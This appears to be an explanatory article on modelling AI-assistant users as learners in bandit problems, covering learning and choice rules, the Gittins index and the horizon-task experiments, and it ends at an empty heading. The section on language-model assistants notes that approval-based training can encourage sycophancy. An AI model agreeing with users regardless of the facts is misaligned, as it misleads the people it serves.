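# Models of human users as learners and what they mean for the design of AI assistants

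## What it means to treat a user as a learner

A user model is an assistant's account of what a user wants, believes and can do. The assistant uses it to predict what the user will do next. Some systems store the model as an explicit list of estimated preferences, while in others it is only implicit in how the system responds. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) noted in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that most work on inferring preferences from behaviour assumes that people already know what they like and act on it, apart from occasional slips. A smaller body of research in economics, psychology and computer science instead models people who are still learning what they like.

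Suppose an analyst writes a weekly report with the help of an AI assistant. The analyst can ask for a full draft and edit it (option A), or write an outline and ask for comments (option B). Option A is quicker, but option B may lead to a report the analyst can defend in a meeting. The analyst has tried neither and does not know which will suit them better. In the first week, the analyst picks option B.

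One way to interpret that choice is to treat the analyst as a noisily optimal chooser, a modelled user who knows which option is best and fails to choose it only through random error. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) uses about the simplest version, in which the user compares two paths and picks the preferred one with a fixed probability $p$, however similar the paths are. If $p = 0.9$ and the assistant starts out thinking either option is equally likely to be preferred, then after seeing the analyst choose B once, it should put the odds at nine to one that the analyst prefers B.

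A learner is a user whose estimates of what is good, true or feasible change with experience. A learner's choice gives an assistant much less evidence about which option is better than the same choice by a user who already knows the options. Suppose an analyst chooses option B over option A without ever having worked with B. The choice can reflect only a hunch about B's benefit. If such hunches are no more accurate than a coin toss, the odds that B is better stay at one to one. If the analyst chose B again after using it for a week, the second choice would be far better evidence than the first.

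The two readings also differ when B comes late. Suppose the analyst picks A for three weeks and then B. With $p = 0.9$, the odds under the noisily optimal reading are now 81 to 1 that the analyst prefers A, and the B is treated as a slip. If the analyst is a learner, the B may instead reflect disappointment with A, or a wish to find out what B is like before settling. An assistant that assumed the noisily optimal reading would then discard the start of a search as noise. This kind of mismatch between the user model an assistant assumes and the way the user really learns or chooses is called misspecification.

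In more refined noise models, the user makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the options widens, but these models still do not describe learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, where their noisy chooser becomes a learner only under the separate assumption that the user's estimates approach the truth over time.

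### The bandit problem and its terms

Researchers often describe a learner's situation as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their average rewards only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In week $t$, the analyst chooses $a_t \in \{A, B\}$ and receives a reward $r_t$, the benefit from that one choice. The average rewards that the two options would bring over many weeks are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. In the version that Chan and colleagues study, the person observes the reward, but the assistant sees only the choice.

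Only the chosen option yields a reward, so the analyst's choices determine what the analyst can learn. Cooke (2017) considers this essential to any model of uncertain taste. It also means that whoever arranges the choices can influence what the analyst learns. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) point out that firms, platforms and policymakers often design the experiences through which consumers discover their preferences. An assistant that always opens with a full draft does something similar, perhaps without anyone intending it. Steering means doing this deliberately, by choosing what a learner sees or receives so that the learner's later choices move towards a target.

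The analyst starts with a belief about how good B will be, called the prior, $p(\mu_B)$. After a week with B, the analyst uses the result to update this belief. The updated belief is the posterior, $p(\mu_B \mid r_t)$, which becomes the prior for the following week. The assistant also has a prior, but it is about the analyst and may be based on little more than what other users tend to prefer.

Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, $a_t = \arg\max_k m_k$, where $m_k$ is the user's current estimate of $\mu_k$. Exploration means choosing an option that currently looks worse, $a_t \neq \arg\max_k m_k$, and learning about it as a result. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) illustrates the difference with the usual example of choosing a restaurant. The reliable restaurant offers a good meal but no new information, while the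 new one risks a worse meal but might turn out to be better than the old favourite. Gopnik explains that good strategies tend to explore first because a learner knows least at the start and has more chances to use information gathered early.

*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) describes two forms of exploration. In random exploration, the analyst's choices vary, so they occasionally pick the option with the lower estimate. In directed exploration, the analyst picks B because they have little experience with it and are uncertain about it. In any single week, an observer cannot tell random exploration from a mistake. The observer also cannot be sure that a choice is exploration at all, because that depends on the analyst's private estimates. An analyst who expects B to be better is exploiting when they choose it, even for the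 first time.

In this literature, regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, $R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$, where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen at time $t$. If A is worth 5 points a week on average and B is worth 7, an analyst who spends two weeks on A and two on B has a regret of 4. An unlucky week with B doesn't add to the regret, because the formula uses average rewards.

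### Tastes, facts and skills

"Finding out what suits" covers several kinds of learning. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) separates learning about one's own tastes from learning about objective circumstances. In the report case, the analyst learns about their own tastes by finding out whether they like working from an outline. The objective circumstances include whether the manager reads past the first page and whether the assistant's drafts get the sales figures right. A user may also be learning a skill, such as how to write an outline that a commentator can give useful comments on.

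An assistant's evidence about a user's taste is mostly indirect. It can observe which option an analyst returns to after trying both, which drafts the analyst abandons halfway, and what the analyst says. Asking directly helps only if the user has an answer, and an analyst in their first week who is asked whether they prefer drafts or comments can only guess.

Facts are easier for the assistant to deal with, because it may have its own evidence to compare with what the user appears to believe, and it can pass the fact on. If the analyst avoids A because they believe drafts misstate the figures, a set of checked figures should change their choice almost at once. Telling them that B is more satisfying should not have the same effect, because they would still have to try it.

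The assistant can see a user's skill in their work by comparing the outline from week eight with the one from week one and counting the gaps its comments had to point out. The standard bandit model also fits skill poorly because it gives each option a fixed average reward, while practice raises $\mu_B$. Rewards in the first month with B are therefore lower than they will be later, and an analyst who treats that month as a fair sample will give up on B too soon.

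### Error, bias and changed taste

A learner's choices depend on what has happened so far. Researchers most often substitute random error for learning, for example by modelling an analyst as noisily optimal. Such an analyst makes mistakes as often in week forty as in week two, regardless of the previous week's result. Changes in behaviour are an imperfect sign of learning, because they can have other causes and learning does not always produce a visible change.

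The experiment by Delaney and colleagues isolates some of the error. Over repeated rounds, 646 participants spent a budget on fictitious fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value in points, which counted towards the participant's pay. Participants began with noisy guesses at these values, and buying a single unit revealed the true one. In 21% of all choices, people took a fruit they had already tried although they could see that another fruit on offer was worth more. Both values were known, so neither exploration nor caution about the unknown can explain these choices. Delaney and colleagues attribute them to error, and report that most of the errors were small and that they became rarer over time. A decline in odd choices is therefore weaker evidence that a user is discovering what they like, since it may only mean that they are choosing with more care.

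A stable bias, such as an analyst's habit of taking whichever option the screen lists first, pushes choices in one direction and survives experience. Ordinary learning can produce a pattern that looks much the same. In the fruit experiment, people's guesses were right on average at the start and too low by the end, because people bought the fruits they overrated and discovered their mistakes, but didn't buy the ones they underrated. In the group that played twenty rounds, beliefs about the fruits people had still not tried ended about 15 points too low on average, on a scale where true values ran from 50 to 80. Most of that group had by then stopped trying anything new. Steady choices are therefore weak evidence that a person knows their own taste. A fair trial of the neglected option better distinguishes bias from mistaken learning, because it may change what a mistaken learner does next,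 while the biased analyst should keep choosing the first option listed.

When a user's taste really changes, the reward itself changes. Suppose the analyst takes over a team, has less time, and now values a quick draft above a well-understood argument. Behaviour from earlier weeks then becomes misleading, whereas for a learner it remains good evidence because the reward being estimated stays fixed. Satiation is a further complication. Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles, and their model accounts for listeners tending to enjoy a style less as they hear more of it. Someone who leaves a favourite for that reason may not be exploring and may well come back.

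Some ambiguity never clears up. As *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) observes, a user may have no fixed preference, find several alternatives equally acceptable, or decide for reasons the assistant cannot observe. If the analyst asks for a draft whenever the deadline is early, and the assistant cannot see the calendar, the switching between A and B will keep looking like noise or exploration however long the assistant watches.

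### Ten visits to the opera

Learning what one likes and changing what one likes are hardest to tell apart when the same experience could do either. Suppose someone with no interest in opera goes ten times and comes to love it. The visits may have revealed a taste that was there all along, or they may have created it.

*Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts by Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, sets out both accounts. If taste is acquired, each exposure adds to it: $s_t = s_{t-1} + g\,x_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the taste for opera in period $t$, $x_{t-1}$ is the amount of exposure to opera in the previous period, and $g$ is a positive constant. If taste is discovered, it is fixed but unknown, and the person experiences what they expected plus a surprise, $e_t$: $s_t = E_{t-1}(s_t) + e_t$. The surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, and its expected value is zero.

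The first equation predicts that if a hundred randomly chosen people each attended ten operas, all of them would come to like opera more. The second predicts that some would find they like it more than they had thought and others less. Outside an experiment, though, people who are unpleasantly surprised stop going. Those who attend a tenth opera are mostly people who have enjoyed the earlier ones, and both equations predict that their attendance will rise. Ticket records may therefore be unable to show which equation is right. The assumption that surprises average zero is also open to doubt, because it requires newcomers to have unbiased expectations, and the fruit experiment suggests that people underrate what they have not tried.

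Asking the person at each visit how much they expected to enjoy it, and how much they did, would give better evidence. If they are discovering a fixed taste, their enjoyment should stay at about the same level from the first night while their expectation rises to meet it. If the taste is growing, enjoyment itself should rise. But enjoyment will also rise as the person gains skill in following the plot and telling the voices apart. *Acquired Taste*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes to Hume the view that good judgement in matters of taste comes partly from education and practice. Whether to call the result a new taste, or an old one responding to things the person can now notice, seems to be partly a choice of words. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette allow that acquisition and discovery may both occur, at successive stages.

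Neither equation captures a person who is acquiring new values. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard calls someone who does this through her own work an aspirant, and contrasts her with a person who gains beliefs or skills that serve the values she already has. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Callard's book *Aspiration* gives the example of someone who takes music appreciation classes and struggles to stay awake at symphonies. This person does not enjoy the music yet but is trying to become someone who does. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes such a person as acting in the knowledge that their own appreciation is defective and needs to improve.

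An opera-goer of this kind goes the first few times in order to learn to like opera, rather than to find out whether they already do. These early visits are therefore only loosely exploration, and they are not exploitation. An assistant would misread this person if it counted attendance as enjoyment, or if it detected their boredom and suggested a film. The analyst might likewise choose B despite disliking outlines, because they want to become someone who thinks a report through before writing it. Whether the analyst's present or later preferences should then count is a moral question, so it can't be settled with a user model.

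### Language-model assistants and approval

Many current assistants are built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text will continue. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to answer requests in conversation. Much of this training uses human approval. In the common form, people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard this method as similar in spirit to inferring preferences from observed behaviour.

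Engineers call the second model a reward model, but its score represents approval rather than benefit to the user. The analyst approves a full draft on Monday, before anyone else has read the report. Part of the benefit depends on whether the analyst can answer on Thursday, when a colleague asks where a number came from. An analyst who already understood what each option brings would have considered this when judging the draft, but a learner may not yet know that it matters. People can also approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and training that rewards such answers can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not the facts warrant it.

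## How learning and exploration are written as models

To predict what a learner will do next, an assistant has to model how each result changes the learner's estimates and how the learner turns those estimates into a choice. Researchers call these the learning rule and the choice rule, and combine them fairly freely. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* crosses two learning rules with four choice rules and compares the eight resulting models. *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence* (Harlé, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pairs one learning rule with five choice rules.

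The analyst from the previous section can serve as a test case for all of these models. Suppose a successful report earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. The analyst has asked for a full draft (option A) in four different weeks, and the report succeeded in three of them. The analyst has never worked from an outline (option B). Before starting, the analyst thought every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each option (a uniform prior).

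### Learning rules

In the standard model of trial-and-error learning, the learner keeps one number per option and moves it part of the way towards each new result. *Social aloofness is associated with non-social explore-exploit decisions* uses the rule in this form:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \alpha\,(r_t - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the current estimate for the chosen option, $r_t$ is the reward, and the gap between them is the prediction error. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the reward. It also sets how fast the learner forgets, because each new result multiplies the weight of every earlier one by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a result has about half its original weight after three more results. The learner keeps no record of how often they have tried an option, so they treat an untested guess of 0.5 and a well-tested average of 0.5 the same way.

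A learner who counts does keep that record. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, describe the belief about each option with two numbers, a sum of rewards $\Sigma$ and a number of observations $n$. A uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure, so $\Sigma$ starts at 1 and $n$ at 2. Each result $r$ turns $(\Sigma, n)$ into $(\Sigma + r,\ n + 1)$. The estimate and its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the learner still is, are

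$$m = \frac{\Sigma}{n}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+1}}$$

A's tally is 4 out of 6, which gives an estimate of 0.667 and a standard deviation of about 0.178. B's is still 1 out of 2, with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.289. Counting is also a prediction-error update, but with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The learner gives every result equal weight and forgets only their order. This is right if success rates never change, but if they do, the learner adapts very slowly, since after a hundred weeks one more result moves the estimate by less than 0.01.

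The Kalman filter, a method that engineers developed for tracking moving quantities, suits rewards that vary along a scale and drift over time. The learner keeps an estimate $m$ and a variance $v$ (the standard deviation squared) for every option. Between choices, all options change a little, as in the version in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*:

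$$m' = \rho\, m + (1-\rho)\,\bar m, \qquad v' = \rho^2 v + \sigma_d^2$$

The estimate slides towards a long-run average $\bar m$ at a speed set by $\rho$, and $\sigma_d^2$ adds uncertainty for the drift the learner has not seen. After a reward $r$, the learner updates the chosen option only:

$$\kappa = \frac{v'}{v' + \sigma_o^2}, \qquad m = m' + \kappa\,(r - m'), \qquad v = (1-\kappa)\,v'$$

The gain $\kappa$ is a learning rate that depends on the learner's uncertainty, and $\sigma_o^2$ is the random variation in single rewards. With the values in that paper ($\rho = 0.9836$, $\sigma_d^2 = 4$, $\sigma_o^2 = 16$), the gain settles at about 0.38 for an option that the learner tries every time. For an option left untried for a long time, it rises to about 0.88, so the next result almost replaces the old estimate. Without drift, the gain keeps falling. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty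 underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020), where average rewards stay fixed, it falls from 0.86 on the first try to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.24 on the next three. *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* uses a variant in which the learner also estimates the amount of drift, so that large surprises make later learning faster.

Some learners expect jumps instead of drift. In the dynamic belief model, which Harlé and colleagues use, the learner thinks that an option's success rate $\theta$ stays the same from one trial to the next with probability $h$, and otherwise resets to a fresh draw from the original prior $q_0$. Before each trial, the belief is therefore a mixture of the last posterior and that prior:

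$$p_t(\theta) = h\,q_{t-1}(\theta) + (1-h)\,q_0(\theta)$$

The learner then updates this mixture on the new result as usual. At $h = 1$, the model reduces to counting. At lower values, the influence of old results fades roughly exponentially, and the estimate for an option the learner stops choosing returns to its starting value. At $h = 0.6$, the learner expects a reset every two and a half trials on average.

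The rules give different estimates for A when the order of results matters. The table shows the estimates after three successes and one failure, with a starting estimate of 0.5 and the failure coming at different points.

| Learning rule | Failure in week 1 | Failure in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Prediction error, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.693 | 0.595 |
| Prediction error, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.906 | 0.469 |
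| Dynamic belief model, $h = 0.6$ | 0.634 | 0.465 |

The estimate for B, the untried option, stays at 0.5 throughout. After a failure in week four, an analyst who learns fast or expects sudden change would rate B above A, but an analyst who counts outcomes would not.

All of these rules assume the learner already knows the structure of the task. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, model a learner who has to infer it. Their learner considers whether the options are independent or coupled, meaning that whenever one would succeed the other would fail. A tennis player serving to an opponent who guesses left or right faces coupled options, because a failed serve to the left is evidence that a serve to the right would have worked. If A and B were coupled, A's three successes would count as failures for B, and the estimate for B would drop to 0.333.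 The analyst would also have no need to explore, since a week with A would reveal as much about B as a week with B.

An analyst who considers the two structures equally likely puts B's chance of success at 0.417. More weeks with A cannot change the odds of either structure, because any run of results from A is equally likely under both. Trying B can change those odds, because two options that both do well over many weeks are not coupled. The analyst therefore has a reason to try B that someone sure of the structure would not have. In Acuña and Schrater's model, the learner starts each new task with fresh estimates of the rewards but keeps what they have learned about the structure.

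### Choice rules

From here on, the analyst learns by counting, which gives estimates of 0.667 for A and 0.5 for B. A greedy analyst always exploits, meaning they pick the option with the higher estimate, which here is A. It would take three more failures in a row to bring A's estimate below 0.5, so a greedy analyst may never learn what B is like.

Under the ε-greedy rule, the analyst takes the best-looking option with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they choose B one time in ten, whether B looks hopeless or almost as good as the best-looking option. The simplest noisily optimal chooser from the previous section has the same form, except that it departs from the option that really is best rather than the one that looks best so far.

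With softmax, the odds depend on how far apart the estimates are:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{m_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. At $\tau = 0.2$, the analyst picks B about 30% of the time, and at $\tau = 0.05$ about 3%. Harlé and colleagues use powers instead of exponentials, $P(k) = m_k^b / \sum_j m_j^b$, which gives B 43% at $b = 1$ and 12% at $b = 7$. The exponential version depends on the difference between estimates and the power version on their ratio, so a fitted value from one study can't simply be carried over to another. Neither version takes uncertainty into account, so the exponential version at $\tau = 0.2$ would still give B 30% if the analyst had tried it a hundred times and succeeded in fifty.

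*Social aloofness* also tests a model with a habit term. This term is a second running score that rises for whichever option the person has just chosen, regardless of the reward. After four weeks with A, this score favours A even if the drafts were poor.

Two simpler rules need no estimates of reward. With win-stay-lose-shift, the analyst tends to repeat an option after a success and switch after a failure. In the strict form, the analyst chooses A if the fourth week went well and B if it did not, regardless of earlier weeks. A user who follows this rule makes poor use of experience but is easy to assist. Harlé and colleagues also include a rule based on counts of successes and failures. When one option has more of both than the other, the person treats the less-used option as the one to explore. They mostly pick it until some switch point, and mostly pick the other option after that. The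 analyst would lean towards B before the switch point and towards A afterwards.

An uncertainty bonus gives directed exploration a formula. The analyst picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation:

$$a_t = \arg\max_k\,(m_k + c\,\sigma_k)$$

B's mean is 0.167 lower than A's and its standard deviation is 0.111 higher, so the analyst switches to B once the weight $c$ exceeds about 1.5. At $c = 2$, B scores 1.08 and A scores 1.02. If B then failed once, its score would fall to 0.80 and the analyst would return to A. If it succeeded, the analyst would stay with B.

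In Thompson sampling, the analyst draws one plausible success rate for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the higher draw. Every success rate for B is still equally likely, so B's draw beats a draw of $x$ for A with probability $1 - x$. Averaged over the draws for A, B's chance of winning is $1 - 0.667$, or one in three. This exploration is random, but unlike softmax exploration, it fades as the analyst learns. If evidence accumulated without changing either estimate, the draws would cluster around the estimates and B would win less and less often.

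Tomov and colleagues combine several of these rules into one formula. With $V = m_A - m_B$ as the difference in estimates, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2(\sigma_A - \sigma_B) + w_3 \frac{V}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first term covers choice by estimated value with constant noise, much like softmax. The second adds the uncertainty bonus, and the third makes choices more random when total uncertainty is high, as in Thompson sampling. With $w_3 = 1$ and the other weights at zero, the analyst picks B 31% of the time. The exact figure for Thompson sampling is 33%, and the small gap arises because the formula treats beliefs as bell-shaped.

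### Looking ahead

None of the rules so far takes account of how many weeks remain. An analyst about to change jobs has little use for new information about B, while one who will write these reports for years has a lot. The knowledge gradient is a rule that includes this. The analyst scores each option as if the coming week were the last chance to learn:

$$\text{score}_k = m_k + H\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j m_j^{+} \mid \text{try } k\big] - \max_j m_j\right)$$

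Here $m_j^{+}$ is the estimate after one more result, and $H$ is the number of weeks left after this one. The term in brackets is how much one more result should improve the best available estimate.

In the analyst's case the bracket is zero for both options. A success with B would raise its estimate to 0.667, equal to A's. Another week with A would move A's estimate to 0.714 or 0.571, both above B's current 0.5. No single result can put B ahead, so the analyst picks A however many weeks remain. Learning about B is still useful, because an analyst who knew both success rates exactly and always used the better option would succeed in 73.8% of weeks on average, against 66.7% for one who stayed with A.

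Edwards and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of the rule when rewards have a minimum and a maximum. They also show that the rule can favour an option that is worse in every respect. Suppose one option has a tally of 1 out of 3 and another 1 out of 4. The second has a lower estimate and is better known, so it offers less immediate reward and less to learn. But one success would raise its estimate from 0.25 to 0.4, above the first option's 0.33, so a knowledge-gradient chooser will take it if the horizon is long enough.

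The Gittins index, which John Gittins developed in the 1970s, takes the whole future into account. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it as a comparison between an uncertain option and a sure one. In its example, a person already holds a prize of 10, can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, or pay for both, and may keep only one prize. The first box contains 14 or nothing with equal probability, and the second contains 18 with a probability of one in five and otherwise nothing. Someone who looks only one step ahead opens the first box, because its expected gain over the prize in hand is 1, against 0.6 for the second. A box's index is the sure prize at which opening the box stops being worthwhile, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The second box has the higher index, so the person should open it first and open the other only if it is empty. This plan is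 worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with the first box.

For repeated choices, the sure option pays a fixed amount $\lambda$ every week. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, gives the recursion for yes/no rewards:

$$V(\Sigma, n) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Sigma}{n} - \lambda + \gamma\left[\frac{\Sigma}{n}\,V(\Sigma+1, n+1) + \left(1 - \frac{\Sigma}{n}\right)V(\Sigma, n+1)\right]\right\}$$

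$V$ is what the learner gains from the uncertain option compared with taking $\lambda$ for good. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes next week's rewards worth slightly less than rewards now, and it can also represent a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the learner's work ends each week. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $V$ is zero. Solving the recursion numerically for the analyst at $\gamma = 0.9$ gives an index of about 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B, so A is the right choice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which corresponds to about a hundred weeks of work ahead, the indices are 0.85 and 0.87, and the analyst should try B. Harlé and colleagues say the knowledge gradient is equivalent to the optimal policy when there are two options with fixed success rates. The analyst's case at $\gamma = 0.99$ is a counterexample, because someone following the knowledge gradient would still choose A.

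Always choosing the option with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward only if the person chooses one option at a time and the unchosen options do not change. The usual proofs also require the options to be independent, though Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, proves the result without assuming independent rewards. Skill that grows with practice fits these conditions, since B improves only when the analyst uses it. The conditions fail for rewards that drift while an option is unused, which are the rewards that the Kalman filter and the dynamic belief model describe.

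The proofs that the index strategy is optimal also rely on a constant discount factor and an unlimited horizon, according to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015). In the paper's counterexample with a fixed end date, someone following the index switches to a second option once that option's expected reward exceeds about 0.082, while the best policy waits until about 0.116. The loss is often small, and in the paper's simulations with two options and short horizons, the index strategy and the optimal one were almost indistinguishable.

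### Why people need shortcuts

Where the Gittins index does not apply, exact planning means working out the best choice for every record of results that the learner might reach. For two options with yes/no rewards over a year of weekly reports, there are 367,290 such records, which a computer can handle. For ten options there are about $3 \times 10^{17}$. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the problem as growing exponentially with the number of options and possible results. The Gittins index splits it into a separate small problem for each option, and Edwards computed the index for 5,151 tallies in just over four minutes. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) proves that choosing by sufficiently accurate estimates of the index comes within any desired margin of the best achievable reward. If options are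 linked, rewards drift or the end date is fixed, splitting the problem this way is no longer guaranteed to give the best choices.

Tomov and colleagues conclude that people and animals must rely on heuristics. Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, makes a stronger claim. It holds that people's shortcuts are close to the best available once the cost of thinking is included. In its simplest form, the person uses the strategy $s$ that maximises

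$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid s] - \text{cost}(s)$$

where the cost covers time, memory and attention. A researcher specifies which mental operations a person can perform and what each one costs, derives the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. The claim doesn't require anyone to carry out this calculation consciously.

The analyst's case shows why a shortcut can be sensible. Even perfect knowledge of both success rates would add only 0.071 successful reports a week over staying with A, or about 0.7 over ten weeks. If working out an ideal plan takes more effort than that gain justifies, a quick rule is the better choice. Over several years, the same effort might be justified.

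Some evidence suggests that rules requiring little calculation can do well. The combined formula of Tomov and colleagues takes the same small amount of calculation at every choice. In their simulations, it picked the better option more often than an uncertainty bonus or Thompson sampling alone, both of which beat softmax. However, they did not measure how much effort the calculations would take a person, so this does not show that people have struck the best balance between effort and accuracy. Acuña and Schrater explain some apparent shortcuts differently, arguing that people who seem to explore too much or too little may be choosing well for someone who doesn't yet know whether the options are coupled. Including mental effort in a model also creates a problem, because researchers who set its weight after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit come out as optimal.

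### Can these models be wrong?

Critics can raise the same objection to learning models in general, that they can explain any choice. Suppose the analyst chooses B in week five. Softmax choice and Thompson sampling would each produce that choice about a third of the time. An uncertainty bonus with a weight of 2 would make it certain, as would greedy choice with a fast learning rate if the fourth week went badly. A researcher who may pick any learning rule, choice rule and parameter values can explain B, and could have explained A just as easily. The problem grows when parameters may vary over time. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* uses a neural network to estimate such parameters. A model with a separate parameter for every choice could fit any record perfectly but could not predict new choices.

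One safeguard against overfitting is to test models on choices they were not fitted to. A researcher estimates the parameters from some of a person's choices, fixes them, and checks the probability the model gives to the rest. For the analyst, softmax at a temperature of 0.2 gives option B a probability of 30%, and ε-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives it 10%, so a choice of B favours softmax by three to one. A choice of A favours ε-greedy by nine to seven. Over many choices, a model that has only fitted the noise in its training data does badly on this test. Harlé and colleagues use a related safeguard, averaging each model's fit over all its possible parameter values, which penalises a model that fits well at only a few of them.

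Such comparisons do reveal differences between the models. *Dopaminergic modulation* ranked its eight models by predictive accuracy, and those with a Kalman filter consistently ranked above those with a fixed learning rate. Acuña and Schrater compared their structure learner with a prediction-error learner that used softmax. They fitted five parameters per person for the prediction-error learner. Their own model had only one free value, the initial belief about coupling, which the evidence soon overrides. It still predicted nearly 34,000 choices better than the more flexible prediction-error learner, so flexibility cannot explain the result. None of the models predicted the 9.4% of the data in which people stuck with an option that the evidence was against.

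The other reply is parameter recovery, in which a researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the model to those choices, and checks whether the fit recovers the original values. Tomov and colleagues did this 1,000 times and found correlations above 0.99 between the true and recovered weights, with almost no correlation among the recovered weights. This shows that the three kinds of influence on choice can be distinguished in the data, but not that people choose this way, since the model generated the choices. The simulated weights also had a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the weights fitted to people were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.005. A near-perfect correlation over such a wide range is weaker evidence that the method can estimate such small values accurately.

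Good recovery also depends on having enough data. The 31 participants in that experiment made up to 320 choices each, and they were told which options had variable rewards. An assistant that has watched one analyst for twenty weeks has twenty choices to learn from, usually without the rewards, and many combinations of learning rule and choice rule would fit them about equally well. Data from other tasks may be of limited help. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* reports that people's fitted learning profiles differ between common tasks, although *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that one form of exploration can be measured across tasks.

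## What the models predict and how people behave

If people are learners, their choices should show patterns that a noisily optimal chooser's would not. People should explore more when more choices remain, which rules that look ahead predict but softmax with a fixed temperature does not. They should lean towards options they know little about, as an uncertainty bonus predicts. They should explore less as they gain experience, which follows from Thompson sampling but not from ε-greedy choice. Unless they learn by counting, the order of past results should also affect their choices.

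Ordinary records of choices are a poor test of these predictions. People return to options that give good results, so after a while the options they know least about are also the ones that have given them the worst results. When someone picks one of these, an observer cannot tell whether they wanted to learn about it or chose badly.

### The horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, used an experiment designed to avoid this problem. In their horizon task, people play short games with two virtual slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, and one pays 4 to 30 points more on average. Individual payouts vary around the machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. The computer dictates the first four choices. In some games the player must try each machine twice, and in others one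 machine once and the other three times. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and knows in advance which it will be. The main analysis uses only the first free choice, because the player's knowledge of each machine does not yet depend on which one they liked.

People show directed exploration if, in the uneven games, they pick the less-tried option more often when six choices remain than when one does. They show random exploration if, in the even games, where neither option offers more information, they pick the lower-paying option more often when six choices remain. Mistakes should be about as common in short games as in long ones, so only the increase in long games counts as exploration.

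Wilson and colleagues recruited 31 students, who played 320 games each. In the long games, the students picked the less-tried option half the time even when its payouts so far averaged 8 points lower. The fitted information bonus is the number of points an option gains from being less well known. It was larger in long games for 25 of the 30 people in the analysis, and decision noise was larger for 28 of them. Going by the reported test statistic, the average increase in the bonus was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual increases, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a dataset of 46 people, which gives a similar figure for the bonus and about 0.9 and 1.1 for noise in the even and uneven games.

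The students did not play optimally, however. An ideal player would have had a smaller information bonus and no decision noise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that noise may partly make up for a badly set bonus. The result supports the direction of the look-ahead models' prediction but gives no reason to think that people carry out the calculation behind it.

Evidence that exploration declines with experience is less clear. Over the six free choices of a long game, people pick both the less-known option and the lower-paying one less and less often. But from the second free choice onwards, these are more and more often the same option, so the decline could be in either form of exploration or in both.

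The order of results affects people's choices even when it should not. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used a version of the horizon task that did not keep the payouts from the dictated rounds on the screen. Participants gave recent payouts more weight, although the machines' averages never changed within a game. The researchers attributed this to reliance on memory. An analyst trying to recall how the last few reports went also relies on memory.

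### The pull of the untried

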